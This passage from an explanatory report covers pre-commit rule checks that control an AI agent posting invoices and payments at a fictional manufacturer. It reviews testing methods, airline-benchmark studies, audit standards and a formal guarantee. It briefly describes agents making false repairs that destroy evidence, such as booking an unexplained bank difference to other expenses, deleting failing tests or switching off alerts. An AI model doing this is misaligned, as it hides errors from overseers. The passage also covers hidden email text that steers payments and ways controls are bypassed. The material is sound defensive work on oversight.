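The same arithmetic helps in choosing a threshold. If a looser definition of "near match" caught 95% of the duplicates but stopped 2% of the genuine invoices, the company would catch five more duplicates and stop about 150 more genuine invoices. That is about 30 unnecessary reviews for each extra duplicate caught, which may be worthwhile for invoices above €10,000 but wasteful for small ones.

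### Six steps from unit cases to enforcement

Marlow can test its rules in six steps, starting with the cheapest and ending with live payments.

| Step | What it reveals that the others don't | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unit cases | Whether a rule matches its policy sentence exactly at the limits | Situations nobody thought of |
| 2. Replay of past postings | How much ordinary work the rules would stop | Errors that only agents make |
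| 3. Planted violations | The share of known violations that gets through | How often such violations occur |
| 4. Deleting clauses | Which parts of a rule no test covers | Rules that nobody wrote |
| 5. Logging without enforcing | How the rules handle the agent's current work and live data | What the agent does after a block |
| 6. Enforcement | Whether the agent recovers and finishes the work | Violations that pass unnoticed |

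A unit case is one invented operation with the result the rule should return. The finance manager should write down the expected results before the developer runs the rule, because a developer who misread the policy will probably make the same mistake in the test. For the rule that a manager must approve payments above €10,000, a first set could be:

| Payment | Approval on record | Expected result |
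|---|---|---|
| €10,000.00 | None | Allow |
| €10,000.01 | None | Hold |
| €18,400 | For this invoice, €18,400 | Allow |
| €18,400 | For this invoice, €9,200 | Hold |
| $12,000, at a test rate of €0.90 | None | Hold |
| €18,400 | The approval records are unavailable | Hold |

The first two rows would reveal the error if a programmer wrote "at least" instead of "above". Auditors test automated controls in a similar way. For a three-way match in SAP, the consulting firm Protiviti (2022) describes reviewing the configured tolerances, then running one case that should pass and one that should fail. With Marlow's 2% tolerance on a €460 housing, a price of €469.20 should pass and €469.21 should trigger a hold.

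Unit tests that run one operation at a time don't reveal timing faults such as the unsafe file deletions described earlier, so Marlow also needs tests in which two payments compete for the same budget.

### Replaying past postings

In a replay, the engine evaluates a year of old postings and payments without changing them. It has to read the records as they were just before each operation. If it reads today's records, every old invoice will look like a duplicate of itself, and a payment may pass because of an approval that a manager entered a week later. If the ERP system keeps only current values for some records, Marlow can't replay the rules that depend on those records and should start saving their old values.

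Someone then has to examine the stops. Some will be real violations that nobody noticed at the time, and Marlow may still be able to recover a duplicate payment it finds this way. The others show where the rules are too strict.

*Think Before You Act* reports how much this step can help. A language model wrote checks in Python for a simulated airline, and the researchers ran them on recorded operations. The model then received up to 16 of the operations its code had stopped, judged whether each stop was justified, and repaired the code. Typical bugs were reading an error message as a customer record and relying on a reservation that had since changed. On airline tasks that weren't used in the repair, the code stopped 11.3% of correct operations beforehand and 1.4% afterward. The researchers also describe a check on agents that hand a customer over to a person, which they switched off for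 the airline because it flagged 26% of handovers in conversations that had otherwise gone well.

Yu and colleagues count refusals separately for each combination of rule and tool, because a condition that suits one tool may make another useless. They flag a combination if it would have refused at least 90% of the calls in successful runs. This threshold identifies rules that make a tool almost unusable, but it is far too lenient for accounting. In their final rule sets, one combination refused five of the six calls to a tool (83.3%) and was not flagged. Another never came up in a successful run, so the replay couldn't test it. Yu and colleagues call the replay a screening result, not a certificate. Marlow could examine every rule that would have refused more than 1% of past postings.

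A low number of stops in the replay is only weak evidence that the rules will catch an agent's errors. If employees made most of last year's postings, the replay contains their mistakes, which may be quite different from an agent's.

### Planting violations

To measure missed violations, Marlow needs operations it knows are wrong. An internal auditor could copy 200 real invoices in a test system and vary the copies in the ways Trustmi found in real duplicates. Some copies keep the invoice number, others get an extra letter or a revision mark, and half arrive in the same payment run as the original. The auditor should submit the copies through the interface the agent uses, because an ERP system's own duplicate check may not run there.

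If the rules stop 180 of the 200 planted duplicates, the estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 93%. That interval assumes that real duplicates resemble the planted ones. The estimate doesn't cover types of duplicate that the auditor didn't think of, and it doesn't show how many duplicates Marlow receives.

The set should also contain legitimate operations that look suspicious, such as two equal orders on one day. Bhadane and colleagues made 15 of their 42 scripted cases clean because a system that stopped everything would score perfectly on the 27 failures alone. They wrote both the rules and the cases, so their results mainly show that the system follows its specification. At Marlow, someone who didn't write the rules should plant the violations.

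### Deleting one clause at a time

Part of a rule may be untested even when every test passes. Deleting a clause and rerunning all the tests shows whether any of them depends on it. For example, Marlow's monthly cap counts payments to a supplier that are "sent or waiting to be sent". If the developer deletes "or waiting to be sent" and nothing fails, no test contains two payments to one supplier in the same run, and Marlow should add one. Sometimes nothing fails because another rule stops the same operations, and then Marlow can decide whether to keep both rules.

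In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested how removing rules affects a system that decides which software tools an AI agent may use in a given task. They used 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several calls that might be harmful only in combination, such as reading customer data and then posting it to an outside website. A version written as ordinary code decided all 20 correctly. After they removed its rules about combinations, it got all 12 single calls right but let through four forbidden combinations. After they removed more exceptions and links between calls, it decided only 12 of the 20 scenarios correctly.

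A company that tested only single calls would therefore have seen no difference after losing a whole group of rules. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect score with all rules in place is unsurprising. They warn that "determinism is not the same as correctness" and recommend using scenarios written by independent authors and running mutation tests, which make a small change to a rule, such as turning > into ≥, and check whether any test fails.

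### Logging without enforcing

In a log-only trial, the engine evaluates every live operation and records what it would have done, but does not block any of them. This is the first test on the agent's current work, with the suppliers, missing fields and slow connections that the test system may lack. The trial should include at least one month-end, when accountants make corrections they rarely make at other times. Marlow has to keep its existing controls during the trial because violations still go through.

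A clerk examines each stop in the log and records whether it was right. The share that were right is the precision. Missed violations are much harder to find. In the month with 10,000 invoices, the engine allowed about 9,860, of which ten were duplicates. A random sample of 300 allowed invoices has only about a 26% chance of containing at least one of those duplicates. A better method is to compare the suppliers' monthly statements with the ledger, or to run a very loose duplicate search that would return too many results for daily use.

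A log-only trial can also overstate the number of false blocks. Suppose Marlow has paid Norwood €55,000 this month, the cap is €60,000, and the agent pays another €10,000. The engine logs a hold, but the payment goes out and the total rises to €65,000. When the agent then pays €3,000, the engine logs a second hold. With enforcement, the engine would have held the €10,000 payment and allowed the €3,000 one. Marlow should recalculate such cases before judging the rule.

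The finance manager should decide before the trial what result would justify enforcement, for instance that at least half the holds are correct and nobody finds a blocked payment that was legitimate. Otherwise, the manager may be tempted to accept whatever the trial shows. Marlow can then enforce the rules one at a time, starting with the most precise, and keep the others in log-only mode.

The agent receives the engine's responses only during enforcement, so only that step shows whether correctly blocking an operation leads to a correct result. Reddy and colleagues measured this for rules in a simulated airline.

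### The airline study

Reddy and colleagues used the airline part of τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The agent, gpt-4o-mini, could look up and change bookings, and GPT-4.1 played the customer. A program then compared the final database with the correct one. The researchers ran each of the 50 tasks five times without checks and five times with them.

Four rules checked the agent's changes and blocked cancellations that the fare rules forbid, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent hadn't read. If a rule crashed, it did not block the change.

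Without checks, 78% of the failures gave no error, as mentioned earlier, and running a task again didn't reliably help, because the agent solved only 8.0% of the tasks in all five attempts. The rules improved both results:

| | Without rules | With four rules |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 29.6% (74 of 250) | 42.0% (105 of 250) |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| Successful runs in a repeat with 15 new runs per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |

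The gain of 12.4 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 21.2 points, and the repeat gave almost the same gain. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a rule blocked something, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks, the success rate rose by five points, which could be chance. In one task, where the customer lies to obtain a forbidden cancellation, the agent succeeded in all 16 runs across several setups with the rules, compared with at most one in 16 without them.

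Reddy and colleagues then audited the blocks of five candidate rules, the four above and one about basic economy tickets. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's own solution also avoids the blocked change. They also removed each rule in turn from the set of five:

| Rule | Blocks | Correct blocks | Precision | Change in success rate without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellations | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
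| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

Together, the five rules were right in 80% of their 320 blocks, but one baggage rule was wrong in 40 of its 42, so a company has to measure precision for each rule. The cancellation rule was right in all 161 of its blocks. This is good evidence for the rule, but weaker than 161 unrelated bookings would provide, because the blocks come from repeated runs of a small number of tasks.

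In the last column, the agent did slightly better without the passenger rule, even though that rule made no wrong blocks. The differences in this column are small compared with the uncertainty in the main result, so they may be chance. A correct block may also sometimes confuse the agent. In one task, the agent kept running into the same block instead of finding a permitted solution, and all five runs failed.

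In the simulated shop, where the tools already enforce the policy, the rules added nothing. The success rate on eight tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. This could be chance, although a bug also blocked corrected attempts that the shop's own tools would have accepted. In a separate set of 200 function-calling tasks, the check never blocked anything.

The gain also depended heavily on the choice of tasks. On eight airline tasks selected because they provoke violations, it was 30 points instead of 12.4. A vendor who demonstrates a product on selected cases can get a similarly inflated result without falsifying any data.

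With GPT-5.2, a stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues call this result only suggestive. They didn't repeat the experiment, and the confidence interval for the increase is 0.4 to 20.8 points. The rules blocked something in 43 of 250 runs, so this model still attempted forbidden changes. However, results were worse than before on three tasks where the rules fired.

The study acknowledges other limitations. The positive result comes from one simulated airline. The rules were written from the policy but tested on the same 50 tasks, and the repeat changed the random seeds but not the tasks. Part of the gain may come from the helpful message after a block, which the study didn't compare with a message that gives no reason. The scores also aren't comparable with the benchmark's public ranking.

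### Newer tests of the same idea

Neither gpt-4o-mini nor GPT-5.2 is a current model, and later tests with other agents gave mixed results. Yu and colleagues tried their rules on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model that also predates the current generation. With the rules, violations fell from 86.9% to 7.1% of the model's changes to the airline's bookings, and it solved significantly more tasks. It also made only 28 changes, compared with 413 without the rules.

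Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, built a check from the same airline policy. It raised the success rate of an agent with 235 billion parameters from 39% to 54%, but made no difference to a smaller agent that rarely broke the policy. In a different benchmark, where the agent had to recognise from ordinary text when a task was due, the check relied on a language model's judgement. Enforcing that judgement made the smaller agent perform worse than it did with no check.

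The most useful comparison is in *Think Before You Act*, because it includes a dummy check that sends back every change once without examining it. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, one run per airline task gave these success rates:

| Check | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Every change sent back once, without examination | 50% |
| Code that tests the records | 68% |
| Code plus a model that answers questions about the conversation | 72% |

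For GPT-4.1, the improvement therefore came from the content of the checks. For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, the dummy check helped as much as the real one, so the agent may have needed only a second attempt. A company can run the same comparison in a test system before it concludes that its rules caused an improvement.

Stronger agents make fewer errors for the check to catch. With Claude Opus 4.6, the full check sent back only 0.08 changes per run, and the share of airline tasks solved in all three runs rose from 72% to 76%, a difference of two tasks. The researchers tested Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models of autumn 2026, only on telephone-support tasks, where the main check relies on a language model's answers.

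Rules also miss errors that break no policy. Of 260 changes that the researchers knew to be right or wrong, 101 were wrong, and 42 of those failed none of the compiled questions, which covered the policy but not the customer's request. The same kind of error would occur at Marlow if a clerk asked the agent to pay invoice NC-4471 and it paid another open invoice that satisfied every rule.

Yu and colleagues also ran tasks without any attack in their simulated bank, and the rules blocked some legitimate operations. The agent completed 79.2% of tasks without the rules and 70.8% with them, although with 16 tasks this difference could be due to chance. One rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. It blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. A company would have the same problem with every new supplier until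 someone added the supplier to the approved list.

None of these studies tested rules on an accounting system, so they can't replace a company's own trial. But they suggest that rules help most when the agent often attempts forbidden changes, the software would accept them, and the records show that those changes are forbidden.

### What auditors ask of an automated control

If a company is listed in the United States, its external auditor may also have to test the check under *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of internal control over financial reporting. The standard is issued by the PCAOB, the board that oversees these companies' auditors. Marlow isn't listed there, but the standard is a good guide to the evidence it should keep.

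The auditor tests whether a control would prevent or detect errors if it worked as designed, and then whether it works that way. AS 2201 ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest: asking people, observing them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking people isn't enough on its own, and neither is the absence of errors in the accounts, so Marlow can't argue that its duplicate rule works just because nobody has found a duplicate this year.

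An auditor may rely on a fully automated control without repeating the last test if the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective and the auditor verifies that the automated control hasn't changed since that test. The standard's term for this is benchmarking. It suits the engine's automatic decisions, but it doesn't cover a manager's decisions about held payments, because the manager makes each one anew.

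To benefit from this, Marlow has to control every change to the rules. Each rule's record already lists its author, checker and start date, and Marlow should add the reason for each change and the test results. Marlow can run the unit cases, planted violations and deletion tests automatically whenever a rule changes. Raising a threshold also requires a replay, and a new rule should go through all six steps.

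The table of thresholds needs the same control as the rules. AS 2201 gives the example of an interest calculation that depends on a table of rates. If someone raises Marlow's approval limit from €10,000 to €100,000 in the table, the program is unchanged, but most large payments no longer need a manager.

Marlow also has to prove that the version it tested is the one in use. The standard mentions reports that list when each program was compiled. A digest of the engine, the rules and the thresholds is better evidence, because a change to the table leaves the compilation date as it was. Marlow can store the digest with the test results, and the engine can write the digest of the running version into every decision:

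```
operation:   release_payment P-0871, NC-4471, €18,400
time:        1 April 2026, 09:14:07
facts read:  approval: none; goods received: 40;
             supplier account: matches the instruction
version:     rules 41, thresholds 12, digest 7c1e…
rule votes:  manager_approval: hold; all others: allow
result:      hold
```

Bhadane and colleagues keep a similar record along with the old rules, so an auditor can rerun a decision without the agent or a language model. In their tests, three repetitions of each case gave identical records. If the auditor gets "allow" for the Norwood payment above, either the log is wrong or a different version was running.

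Rerunning decisions can't reveal payments that never reached the engine. The auditor can find those by repeating Marlow's daily comparison with the bank statement for the whole year, since a computer can match the payments.

The auditor also has to repeat the original test after some time, partly because the business may change while the rule stays the same. AS 2201 describes a control designed for positive amounts that stops working when negative ones appear. Marlow's monthly cap could fail in this way if the ERP system starts to record refunds as negative payments. A €20,000 refund from Norwood would then lower the month's total and allow another €20,000 in payments.

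### Guidance on AI and changes to the agent

COSO, an American organisation whose internal control framework many companies use, published *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* in February 2026. According to the guidance, the framework's five components still apply to generative AI. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* lists automated transaction processing and autonomous task execution among the uses the guidance covers, which fits an agent that posts invoices. UWCISA (2026) notes in its summary that AI output needs validation and that models, prompts and data change often, sometimes without notice.

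COSO's guidance isn't a PCAOB standard, and more specific requirements may follow. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that commenters asked the PCAOB in dozens of letters to make AI a top priority.

Agents change often, so it is hard to rely on last year's test of one. A rule engine is easier to audit because Marlow decides when its rules change. But a new model may, for example, make fewer arithmetic mistakes and more duplicate postings, which can change the rules' catch rate and precision even if the rules stay the same. AS 2201 lists changes in the volume or nature of transactions among the risks to a control. When Marlow replaces the agent's model, it should keep enforcing the existing rules, run the planted violations through the new agent's interface, and examine the first month's stops as closely as it did in the log-only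 trial.

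## What the design guarantees and under which conditions

A pre-commit check can provide a guarantee that holds for any agent, however poor, whereas test results apply only to the agent tested. No committed operation will break the rules if every change to the records must pass the check and the check admits only operations that satisfy the rules in the current state of the records.

Let o be an operation and s the state of the records when it commits:

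```
if    o commits in s         →  the check allowed o in s
and   the check allows o in s →  every rule holds for o in s
then  o commits in s         →  every rule holds for o in s
```

The guarantee does not depend on any property of the agent, so it holds equally for a strong model and for someone using the agent's stolen password. But it covers only the rules the company has written and only operations that commit, so an agent that never submits anything also satisfies it.

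### The authority-separation theorem

Chang and Geng prove a version of this guarantee for Mnemosyne, their research system. They call it the authority-separation theorem, because an agent can propose changes but has no authority to make them. Mnemosyne records every committed change in a log and never deletes an entry. It computes the current state by replaying the entries that no later entry has reversed.

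The theorem has three assumptions:

1. Agents, and all other programs that suggest changes, can only submit proposals.
2. The log grows only when the system adds an admitted proposal.
3. The check admits a proposal only if it satisfies the rules in the current state.

The proof is by induction on the length of the log. At the start, the log is empty or holds only trusted records, so every entry is valid. Suppose the first k entries are valid. The first two assumptions imply that the next entry is a proposal the check admitted, and the third implies that it satisfied the rules. The first k + 1 entries are therefore valid too, and the same argument applies to every later entry.

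When a company adds a check to an ERP system with years of old records, the check's reliability depends on whether those records are correct. If Marlow's supplier file already contains a fraudster's bank account, the account rule will allow payments to that account because they match the file. Marlow should therefore review the files its rules read before it relies on the check.

Chang and Geng call the theorem deliberately simple. The hard part is writing the rules and computing the current state correctly. They test that their code meets the assumptions but do not claim to have proved that it does.

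### How Mnemosyne performed in tests

Chang and Geng compared Mnemosyne with versions that let proposals through unchecked or with weak checks. The proposals came from scripts:

| Test | Invalid changes committed by the least protected version | Invalid changes committed by Mnemosyne | Valid changes admitted by Mnemosyne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers that try to write without permission | 35 | 0 | 5 |
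| 80 simultaneous proposals for a shared resource | 48 | 0 | 32 |
| 60 proposals of varying quality | 37 | 0 | 23 |

The comparison versions were designed to fail, so the results show only that the check works as written on these cases. The last test also illustrates that a better agent gets more proposals admitted. Mnemosyne admitted eight of ten proposals from the most capable script and one of ten from a hostile script, and it admitted no invalid changes from either.

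Two small trials used real language models (Claude, GPT and two versions of DeepSeek) to schedule jobs on factory machines, a task quite different from accounting. In the first, the models submitted 40 plans. In the second, they submitted 40 responses to disruptions, such as a machine failure, that occurred after part of the schedule had run. The rules required the models to leave completed work and evidence unchanged and to limit the size of any repair.

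None of the 80 proposals led to an invalid commit, meaning one that broke the declared rules. This doesn't show that the admitted schedules were good. In the second trial, Mnemosyne admitted 24 proposals and rejected 16, including four for explicit safety reasons. One rejected repair changed two steps when the limit was one.

On a local SQLite database, the check reduced throughput by only 6.6% for 1,000 operations, 5.2% for 5,000 and 6.5% for 10,000. Throughput fell as the log grew, with or without the check, but Mnemosyne still handled about 555 operations a second in the largest test. At that speed, Marlow's 2,000 monthly payments would take about four seconds. Rules that fetch an approval from another system would take longer.

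### Five conditions and what happens when they fail

Applied to a company's payments, the guarantee has five conditions. Each of the following invoices goes wrong because one of them fails:

| Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Every write path passes the check | An employee pays NC-4471 on the bank's website. The ERP system has no record of this, so the agent pays it again. |
| The rules match the policy | The finance manager meant the €10,000 limit to include tax, but the rule tests the amount before tax. A bill for €9,500 plus 19% tax goes out at €11,305 without approval. |
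| The facts are true | A warehouse worker records 40 housings when only 30 have arrived. Marlow pays €4,600 for the missing ten. |
| Nothing relevant changes between the check and the commit | The engine allows €18,400 for NC-4471. Before the payment leaves, a clerk enters a credit note for five cracked housings. Marlow pays €2,300 too much. |
| The rules always reach an answer | Two credit notes refer to each other by mistake. A rule that follows the references to find the original invoice runs forever, and the payment is late, or leaves unchecked if the engine fails open. |

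An open write path is the most serious failure because it bypasses every rule, while a wrong rule or a false fact affects only the decisions that depend on it. Marlow can meet the last condition by choosing a suitable rule language. Palumbo and colleagues use Datalog, a language from database research in which rules always finish with a single answer when the set of facts is finite. A Datalog rule could follow the two credit notes and still finish, because evaluation stops when the rule produces no new facts. Their version also lets rules call outside functions, and a company that uses them must make sure they finish too.

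Chang and Geng's design guarantees only that committed changes are consistent with the observations in the system, not that those observations match the physical world. Marlow can never fully confirm that they match by examining its own software, so for the missing housings, someone has to count the stock.

### Why the check can't make Marlow pay on time

The check can enforce "never pay an invoice twice" but not "pay every valid invoice on time". Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, explained in 2000 why some policies are out of reach for a monitor that watches a program's steps and can only stop it before a forbidden one. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if it meets three requirements. Here, a run is a sequence of steps:

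```
1. The policy tests each run on its own:
   policy(runs) = ok(r) for every run r
2. A bad beginning can't become good later:
   if not ok(b), then not ok(b followed by c), for every c
3. Every bad run is already bad after finitely many steps:
   if not ok(r), then not ok(b) for some finite beginning b of r
```

The first requirement excludes a policy such as "text hidden in an email must not influence whom the agent pays". To test it, Marlow would need to compare whom the agent paid with whom it would have paid in a separate run without the email. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule. For example, Palumbo and colleagues block a message to an outsider if it may depend on both an untrusted document and secret data. This also blocks some harmless messages.

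The second requirement affects how the agent should submit ledger entries. If it posts a debit and then the matching credit, the ledger is out of balance in between. The monitor would have to refuse the debit, because the agent might stop before posting the credit. Marlow avoids this by making the whole entry one operation.

The policy "Pay every valid invoice eventually" fails the third requirement because no finite history can break it. Marlow could still pay tomorrow, however long Norwood has been waiting.

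Policies that meet all three requirements are called safety properties, which are roughly rules that something bad must never happen. "Never pay twice" is an example. A second payment breaks the rule, nothing that happens later can undo the violation, and the check can refuse that payment before it goes out.

Adding a deadline turns the payment rule into a safety property too. If Norwood hasn't received its money by the end of 1 April, the policy is permanently broken. But the check still can't enforce the deadline, because it can't prevent midnight from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes steps that a monitor can prevent from steps it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

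Rules can still involve time if the check can refuse the step they forbid. Basin and colleagues give the example of banning logins for three time units after a failure. Marlow could similarly ban payments to a supplier for three days after its bank account changes.

A guarantee against violations isn't enough to make a check useful. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces a looser one, and that in the extreme case a monitor permits nothing at all. Marlow could avoid paying any invoice twice by blocking all payments, but then no invoice would be paid. Basin and colleagues therefore require a monitor to stop every run that breaks the policy and no run that complies. A rule engine that holds possible duplicates prevents more duplicate payments, but it also holds some legitimate ones.

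### Checks that can add or change operations

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors that can stop a program, suppress single actions and insert new ones. Such a monitor can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties. For example, it can hold a debit until the matching credit arrives, then post both together.

A monitor that can insert operations can also help Marlow pay on time. It could keep a list of approved invoices and submit a payment on the due date if the agent hasn't done so. This works only if someone has entered the invoice, Marlow has enough money and the bank is available. But if NC-4471 still has no approval on 1 April, Marlow can't both pay it on time and obey the approval rule, so a manager has to decide.

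The inserted payment should pass the same check as the agent's payments, since a timer that writes directly to the records is another way to change them. Chang and Geng tested this with stored obligations that become active when a certain event happens. Timers with direct write access made 16 unauthorised changes. Mnemosyne allowed the obligations only to submit proposals. It admitted four of the 24, rejected the rest, and made no unauthorised changes.

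Letting the engine alter an operation is riskier than having it reject the operation and let the agent submit a new one. Suppose the agent submits a payment of €1,840 for NC-4471, and the engine changes this to the open amount of €18,400. If the €1,840 was meant for a different invoice, the engine has turned a €1,840 mistake into an €18,400 one. Harmless changes, such as removing spaces from an invoice number, are fine.

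### Operations that satisfy every rule and are still wrong

Suppose a fraudster sets up a company called Alder Tooling and uses forged papers to get it onto Marlow's list of approved suppliers. A dishonest purchasing clerk orders 20 tool sets for €8,600, and an accomplice in the warehouse records their delivery, although no tools exist. The agent then receives an invoice. The engine allows the payment because the supplier is on the list, the bank account is the one on file, the order, delivery record and invoice agree, and the amount is too small to need a manager's approval.

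Separation of duties makes this fraud harder because the fraud then requires two dishonest employees. To detect it, Marlow has to look outside its records, for instance by counting the tools or, for a consulting invoice, by asking whoever was supposed to receive the advice.

An honest agent can also produce a permitted but wrong entry by choosing the wrong account. If it books Norwood's housings as maintenance costs instead of stock, the entry still balances and the amount is correct, but this month's profit is too low by up to €18,400. Marlow can prevent this error with a rule that orders for stock items must go to the stock account. A rule for taxi rides is harder to write because a ride may be a travel expense or part of the cost of a customer's project.

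*Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) measured how common such errors are in cryptocurrency accounting. Models had to reconstruct complete journal entries from the evidence. With three attempts per task, the best model solved 56.78% of the tasks. In the best of the three attempts, all asset quantities and 97.8% of base amounts were correct. The remaining errors were mainly wrong accounts and missing lines. A rule that compares debits with credits would catch few of these errors.

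Permitted operations can also add up to a harmful result. Suppose the agent pays 60 valid invoices early on Monday, for €700,000 in total, and Marlow then can't pay wages on Wednesday. The guarantee covers such a total only if someone has thought to limit it. Once someone thinks of this problem, a rule that keeps enough cash for wages is easy to write. Adding it doesn't weaken the old rules, because in Schneider's theory several monitors working together enforce all their policies at once.

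### Errors that build up over months

In AccountingBench, Penrose's 2025 test of monthly bookkeeping, the models' accounts were nearly right after one month but far off later. According to Public Accountant, the models miscategorized some transactions and recorded others before fully understanding the source data. They then struggled to correct these mistakes, became confused and gave up, which led to further errors.

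A check on single entries would probably have allowed many of these mistakes, and it might also allow a bad correction. Suppose Marlow's ledger shows €1,240 more in the bank than the bank statement does. The agent can make the two agree by booking €1,240 as "other expenses". The entry balances and is below every limit, but the cause of the difference, perhaps a duplicate payment, is now hard to find.

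To prevent this kind of false repair, Chang and Geng's Mnemosyne admits a repair only if checking it against the rules confirms that it fixed the problem, or if the evidence of the problem stays visible. They tested this rule mainly on software-style cases, such as deleting a failing test or switching off an alert. Two versions without the rule each committed 20 repairs that destroyed evidence. Mnemosyne committed none and admitted all eight valid repairs.

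For Marlow, the rule could hold any correction that doesn't refer to a document explaining the difference. The €1,240 would stay in a suspense account, a temporary account for unexplained amounts, until someone finds the cause. The engine can check whether a document is attached, but a person has to judge whether it explains the difference.

Newer tests suggest that bookkeeping remains difficult, although none repeats AccountingBench with current models. In *FinBalance*, a program computed a balance sheet from each model's journal entries and compared it with the one the model wrote. For DeepSeek Chat, the computed version was correct in 47.3% of cases and the model's version in 6.7%. A company can avoid that gap by letting the ERP system add up the accounts, as it normally does, but the 52.7% of cases in which the computed version was also wrong need better journal entries. Of the harder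 tasks set by Benchek and colleagues, 58% were never completely solved by any model in any run.

### Will better models make the check unnecessary?

Some evidence suggests that models are catching up with people on routine work. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports that leading models did better than outsourced accountants at classifying 2,000 transactions from four businesses. An independent panel of accountants set the correct answers. The test covered only classification, and Digits has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells accounting software that it says outperforms these models. Benchek and colleagues expect progress to come mainly from better models, including models that refuse to post an entry without enough evidence.

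If this continues, violations will become rarer and more of the holds will be false alarms, so Marlow could drop its least precise rules.

Some errors happen because the agent lacks a fact that the check can look up or control. Even a perfect agent can't tell whether a payment went through if the bank's reply gets lost, whether another agent is about to spend the same budget, or whether a manager really approved a payment if it has only an email to go on.

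The remaining risk also depends on volume. An agent that gets 99.9% of payments right would still make about two wrong payments a month at Marlow. Exact rules for approvals and bank accounts need few resources to run and cause few false blocks, so they are worth keeping even for a very good agent, just as companies keep them for experienced accountants.

### Are rules too rigid for real business?

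Suppose Norwood is short of cash and will deliver the next housings only if Marlow pays in advance. Without the housings, Marlow's production stops. Paying in advance is sensible, but the rule "pay only for goods that have arrived" prevents it.

Marlow can make the rule less strict by allowing an advance payment if the finance manager approves the amount and the delivery date. The engine then holds the payment until she approves both. The written policy already requires employees to ask her. But they may have made such payments for years without asking, and if so, the new check will create a backlog of held payments. Marlow can find many of these cases beforehand by running past payments through the check, then decide whether to change the policy or the practice.

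Rules can also be less rigid when they use more context. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a ban on all external email stops attacks but also a lot of ordinary work. Their system, FORGE, checks which documents may have influenced a message. In a benchmark of attacks on agents, FORGE was about as secure as a stricter method that tracks the flow of information, and it let agents complete substantially more tasks.

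More information doesn't always help, however. Ravindran and Deochake tested rules that decide whether a software tool is safe to install, using 16 tools, half of them malicious. The rules were right 88% of the time when they used the tools' descriptions, system calls and observed effects. Adding an analysis of the source code revealed more risky behaviour but also made the rules block more harmless tools. The percentages are very uncertain with only 16 tools, but the same problem occurs in accounting, where almost any large invoice has something unusual about it if a rule checks enough fields.

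The objection is strongest when most transactions are exceptions. A three-way match would hold nearly every invoice at a young company that buys most things without purchase orders. The company would do better to start with rules that fit how it already works, such as paying only into approved bank accounts and limiting total spending, and leave the matching to people until it uses purchase orders regularly.
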